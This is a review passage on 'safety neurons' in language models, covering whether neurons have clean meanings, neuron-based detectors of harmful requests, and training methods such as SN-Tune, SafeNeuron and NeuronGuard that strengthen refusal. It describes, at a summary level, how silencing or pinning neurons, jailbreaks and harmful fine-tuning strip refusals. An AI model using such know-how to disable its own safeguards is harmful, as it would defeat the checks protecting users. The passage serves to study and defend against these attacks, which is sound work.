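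Two publications from Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, challenged this view in late 2026. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated roles have extended one role step by step. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Treating each neuron's positive and negative values as separate halves, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the halves in Qwen3-32B have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on how broadly one defines a role.

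It matters whether we count a safety neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron in Qwen3-14B responds to adult material with one sign and to warnings with the other. It could count as two units with one function each, but silencing the neuron removes both functions.

In November, Tigges and colleagues published measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts to zero, its loss, or average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the team concedes that some are truly polysemantic. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the test used random text as the comparison. A description of a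 safety neuron would need to let a model predict that the neuron fires on a dangerous question about medicines but not on a harmless one, which would be much harder.

Arora and colleagues had already found that tracing a model's behavior takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, tested three common objections to studying neurons, mainly by looking at what neurons write:

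- A neuron may have several meanings at once. Neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- The meaning of an output vector may depend on the layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model.
- A model may spread a fact over too many neurons to follow. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

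Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the model adds only in certain contexts. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The prompts alone would suggest that the neuron has two unrelated roles, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. Safety neurons could similarly have one output that contributes to refusal in some contexts and to something else in others.

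A direct reply to Goodfire came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, it measured how many neurons the model must keep at each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
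|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The reply also questions whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. An expert's neurons may seem specialized only because the router sends that expert a limited range of tokens. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated this test on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

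These results weaken the claim that models use few neurons at a time, but they don't show that the neurons lack clear meanings. Cammarata found that in image models with more capacity, a general car neuron splits into neurons for specific kinds of car. A larger language model might likewise need more neurons because each does a narrower job. The larger numbers are still a practical problem for safety research, because a refusal in a large model could involve too many neurons to check one by one, even if each had a clear meaning.

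testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the Goodfire results hold for models with unpublished designs.

If Goodfire is right, researchers can give individual neurons accurate names, but "safety" may rarely be the right one. A neuron that detects adult material has a specific function, but a model can use it to refuse a request, write a content warning or classify a film. To be called a safety neuron on its own, a neuron would have to respond to dangerous requests rather than dangerous subjects, and silencing it would have to change refusals and little else. Kazemi and colleagues' neurons meet part of the first condition, since one of them stays inactive on a question about a "murder of crows". It is still unclear whether they meet the second, because the researchers altered the neurons by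 fixing them at extreme values, which also lowered most of the models' scores on general knowledge.

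## Can safety neurons be used to detect harmful requests or strengthen refusal?

Both uses work to some extent. One neuron can separate harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as a dedicated safety classifier, and training a small set of neurons can make a model refuse far more often. These results may not depend on finding the right neurons, because random ones sometimes do nearly as well.

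### Predicting a harmful reply

Chen and colleagues built a detector that uses a model's neuron activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the reply will be harmful. A developer could use it to block a harmful reply before the model generates any text. Because the detector classifies the reply rather than the request, the correct prediction is "safe" when someone asks for help with a crime and the model is going to refuse.

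The detector uses logistic regression, which turns the activations into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢaᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b. Suppose b is −1 and two neurons have weights of 2 and −1. If their activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the probability of a harmful reply is 82%.

Chen and colleagues labeled a reply from Llama-2-7B as harmful if its cost score was above zero. They trained the detector on BeaverTails and tested it on four other datasets. For comparison, they trained detectors on layer-matched random neurons and on random neurons from the last layer. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

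| Neurons used | JailbreakLLMs | HarmBench | HH-RLHF-Harmless | RedTeam | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 safety neurons | 78.2 | 76.0 | 77.8 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| 150 random, layer-matched | 74.4 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| 150 random, last layer | 76.4 | 69.0 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| 1,500 safety neurons | 80.5 | 72.5 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 79.4 |
| 1,500 random, layer-matched | 80.8 | 69.1 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
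| 1,500 random, last layer | 79.9 | 69.8 | 82.6 | 81.7 | 78.5 |
| None (always guess the more common label) | 54.6 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 61.5 |

(The paper gives the last average as 65.8, which doesn't match its four results.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons carry more information about the safety of the reply than layer-matched random neurons do. With 1,500 neurons, however, the advantage is only 0.6 points, and all of it comes from HarmBench. The random neurons did slightly better on the other three collections. With 150 neurons, the advantage is 2.8 points, but nearly all of it comes from HarmBench and JailbreakLLMs.

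We would expect this if information about harm is already in the residual stream. Every neuron in a layer reads from that stream, so a large enough random sample will pick up the same information. The detector's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons have a special role in safety.

Chen and colleagues also used a detector trained on HH-RLHF-Harmless to block replies. The remaining replies had lower average cost scores, both in unaligned models and in models that had already had safety training. But these averages leave out the blocked replies, so a detector that blocked nearly everything could also produce a low average. To judge whether the safeguard is useful, we would need to know how many harmless replies it blocked.

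### Detecting harmful requests with one neuron

Kazemi and colleagues detected harmful requests using the neurons that suppress refusal when pinned. They flagged a request if a neuron's most extreme activation, measured over the tokens that follow the request, passed a threshold. They tested the method on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with safe ones that look dangerous, and compared it with Llama Guard 3.

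One of their measures was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If three harmful prompts score 5, 3 and 1, and two safe prompts score 2 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working detector needs one. In this example, a detector with a threshold of 2.5 catches two of the three harmful prompts and flags no safe ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches all three but also flags one safe prompt. Lowering the threshold therefore raises recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) from 67% to 100% but reduces precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) from 100% to 75%.

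The results on XSTest were:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.848 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.975 | 0.834 | 0.949 |

For every 100 harmful prompts in the test, the neuron catches 95 and raises 17 false alarms, while Llama Guard catches 83 and raises four or five. The two detectors have almost equal AUROCs, so most of the difference comes from their thresholds, and the neuron's higher recall doesn't make it the better detector.

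Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, so the neuron flags about 14% of the safe prompts and Llama Guard about 4%. If only 1% of real requests were harmful and these rates stayed the same, about 7% of the neuron's alarms would be correct, compared with 19% of Llama Guard's. Both should have higher precision than this in practice, because most harmless requests look less dangerous than those in XSTest.

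The neuron's main advantage over Llama Guard is that it requires less additional compute, because it is about a third of the way through a model that has to process the request anyway. Llama Guard is a separate model with 8 billion parameters.

The detector's main weakness may be that it reflects the model's tendency to refuse. Kazemi and colleagues selected the neuron partly for its effect on refusal. If a jailbreak works by suppressing this neuron, the detector will miss the request for the same reason that the model complies with it. XSTest consists of plain questions, so it can't rule this out. A better test would use harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

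### Detectors that need no labeled examples

Both of these detectors depend on labeled examples. Kazemi and colleagues ranked their candidates using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then chose among them using a further set of harmful requests. Shone and Dunlap instead used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and its contribution to the model's output.

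These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They could therefore be most useful for detecting new kinds of harm, before anyone has collected labeled examples.

### Strengthening the signal during use

A developer can also change safety neurons while the model is running. *SafeNexus* triples their activations, which has little effect on prompts that barely activate them. But this also triples any contribution the neurons make to ordinary text, so the method relies on a selector that leaves out general-purpose neurons.

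*Tripwire* (2026) uses the same neurons for detection and refusal. When the neurons indicate a harmful request, the method holds them at values that trigger the model's normal refusal. The paper suggests that these neurons both recognize harm and, through their continued activity, cause the refusal. As support, it cites evidence that models stop refusing when researchers silence such neurons. But silencing would also end refusals if the neurons had only one of these roles, so this evidence can't show that they have both.

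*Tripwire* makes a more convincing criticism of methods that use a trained classifier to select neurons. The classifier can give a neuron a large weight for responding to something that accompanies harm rather than to harm itself, and researchers don't know how many of the selected neurons are false positives. *Tripwire* therefore uses statistical tests to select neurons specific to harm, and reports almost no loss of general ability.

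### Training only the safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues developed SN-Tune, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests by updating only its safety neurons and leaving all other weights unchanged. Their harm scores, on which lower is safer, were:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 4.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | About 100 | 5.3 |
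| Llama-3-8B, base | About 100 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-7B, base | About 100 | 13.8 |

The starting scores are much higher than the rates of harmful replies in the same team's silencing experiment, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

Zhao and colleagues report that SN-Tune doesn't reduce general ability. This is a clear advantage over zeroing rows of weights, which Eswar and colleagues found raised refusals but badly damaged mathematical ability. But general ability tests can miss excessive caution. A model that refused every question that looked dangerous would get an excellent harm score and could still do well in mathematics.

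A low harm score after training also doesn't prove that the selected neurons were the right ones to train. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, training random neurons instead gave most of the improvement in two of three models. Most of Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons are in attention layers, so SN-Tune provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

Shi, Jin and colleagues took a similar approach in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*. They used gradients to find neurons that are sensitive to attacks, then trained those neurons. They report that more than 90% of replies were safe afterward and that general performance was preserved.

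Training can also change safety neurons without targeting them. Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold, a defense against harmful fine-tuning that trains a model only on its outputs. Many of the neurons they had linked to safety became more active again, and the model complied with far fewer harmful requests. Targeting safety neurons may still help protect the model's other abilities.

Later fine-tuning for an ordinary task can undo safety training if it changes the same neurons. Zhao and colleagues therefore made a second version of SN-Tune, which trains only the safety neurons that don't overlap with those the model uses for general tasks. The aim is to keep later training from changing the neurons that support refusal.

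### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Strengthening a small set of neurons can leave a model just as dependent on them. SafeNeuron, which Wang, Liang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tries to reduce this dependence. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SafeNeuron finds the safety neurons by comparing activations on safe and unsafe inputs, then freezes them during DPO, so that any further improvement in safety has to come from other parts of the model.

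Freezing a neuron fixes its weights, but the neuron still contributes to refusal during training, so the rest of the model only has to learn what is missing. NeuronGuard, Gao and colleagues' own method, silences the safety neurons during part of the training, so that training relies more on the other neurons to produce refusal.

Suppose four neurons contribute to the logit gap between refusal and compliance, which would be −1.5 without them. At first, only neuron A contributes. The numbers below are invented:

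| Training | A | B | C | D | Gap | Gap without A | Gap without A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Strengthen A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Freeze A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Train with A silenced | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The second and third methods produce the same gap, so tests on harmful prompts alone might not distinguish them. They differ only when someone silences A. Freezing A protects the model against the loss of A alone, but not against the loss of A, B and C together. Researchers therefore need to select neurons again after training, because silencing only the original set wouldn't show whether the model now depends on a new set.

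### Selecting neurons again after training

Gao and colleagues ran this kind of test on SafeNeuron and NeuronGuard, but there seems to be no equivalent test of SN-Tune. They fine-tuned three models on ordinary tasks, with and without the defenses, then selected safety neurons in the trained models and silenced them. They also ran two harder tests on Llama. One repeated the selection five times, silencing more neurons each time. The other used a nonlinear classifier to find neurons that a linear one might miss. The table shows, for models fine-tuned on a sentiment task, the percentage of replies to StrongREJECT prompts that Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

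| Model and test | No defense | SafeNeuron | NeuronGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one selection | 89 | 22 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one selection | 83 | 21 | 2 |
| Falcon3-7B, one selection | 81 | 28 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five selections | 83 | 42 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, nonlinear selection | 75 | 33 | 5 |

SafeNeuron made the models much harder to disrupt, but the rate of unsafe replies in Llama nearly doubled when the selection was repeated. This fits the toy example, in which freezing creates some backup but not enough to make up for the loss of several neurons.

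SafeNeuron also reduced accuracy by 6 percentage points on sentiment, 9 on news classification, 6 on judging grammar and 5 on GSM8K. NeuronGuard lost about 3 points on average, although it did worse than SafeNeuron on GSM8K in Qwen. Each of SafeNeuron's four losses was the same in all three models, which is odd because separate training runs would normally vary more. An independent team should therefore repeat the comparison, especially since the developers of a rival method ran it.

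The percentages of unsafe replies may also make the defenses look better than they are. Llama Guard can label a reply safe because the reply is useless, and Gao and colleagues don't report how coherent the models were after the silencing or test whether the models refuse harmless requests. NeuronGuard trains the model to give a fixed refusal to 750 harmful requests but uses its 750 harmless requests only to select neurons, so only the training on the ordinary task might discourage unnecessary refusals.

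### Why NeuronGuard works

NeuronGuard uses a linear classifier to select the top 5% of neurons in each layer, and repeats the selection every 200 training steps. It trains the model to refuse both with and without those neurons, and penalizes differences between the model's predictions in the two cases. It also adjusts the updates when safety training conflicts with task training.

Gao and colleagues removed parts of the method to test which mattered. With refusal training alone, 71% of Llama's replies were unsafe after the neurons were silenced. Training with the neurons silenced, but without the penalty for different predictions, gave 78%, while the complete method gave 4%. Silencing neurons during training was therefore not enough to make refusal robust, although it may be essential in combination with the penalty.

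Reselecting the neurons more often also helped. When Gao and colleagues did it every 800 steps instead of every 200, unsafe replies rose from 4% to 26%. This suggests that the neurons supporting refusal change during training, so a list made at the start becomes outdated.

Refusal training alone worked much better against jailbreaks. It lowered the average rate of unsafe replies across five kinds of jailbreak from about 25% to 9%, while NeuronGuard lowered it to 1%. Protecting the neurons as well is therefore most valuable when outsiders can alter the model, such as when a developer publishes its weights.

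Gao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for NeuronGuard. They assume that an attacker succeeds by exploiting any one of a layer's s safety neurons, each with an independent probability α of success. The chance that at least one attempt works is

P = 1 − (1 − α)^s

With ten neurons and a 10% chance for each, P is 65%. If the defense silences eight, leaving two to exploit, P falls to 19%.

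This doesn't describe the finished model, because NeuronGuard silences neurons only during training. They are active again when people use the model, so an attacker could still target all ten. The formula also implies that adding safety neurons makes a model easier to attack, since P rises to 88% with 20 neurons, yet spreading refusal over more neurons is meant to make attacks harder. The support for NeuronGuard therefore has to come from the experiments.

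### Selectors and directions still to test

All of these tests selected neurons with classifiers that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, much as NeuronGuard does during training. *Mask2Shield* (2026), another defense against the loss of safety neurons, also selects them with a classifier, using the procedure from *NeuroStrike*. A model could learn to withstand losing the neurons that such classifiers find and still depend on others. Selecting neurons by attribution would be a more independent test.

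Spreading refusal over more neurons may also do little to protect against removal of the refusal direction if the additional neurons all write along it. Gao and colleagues didn't test this.
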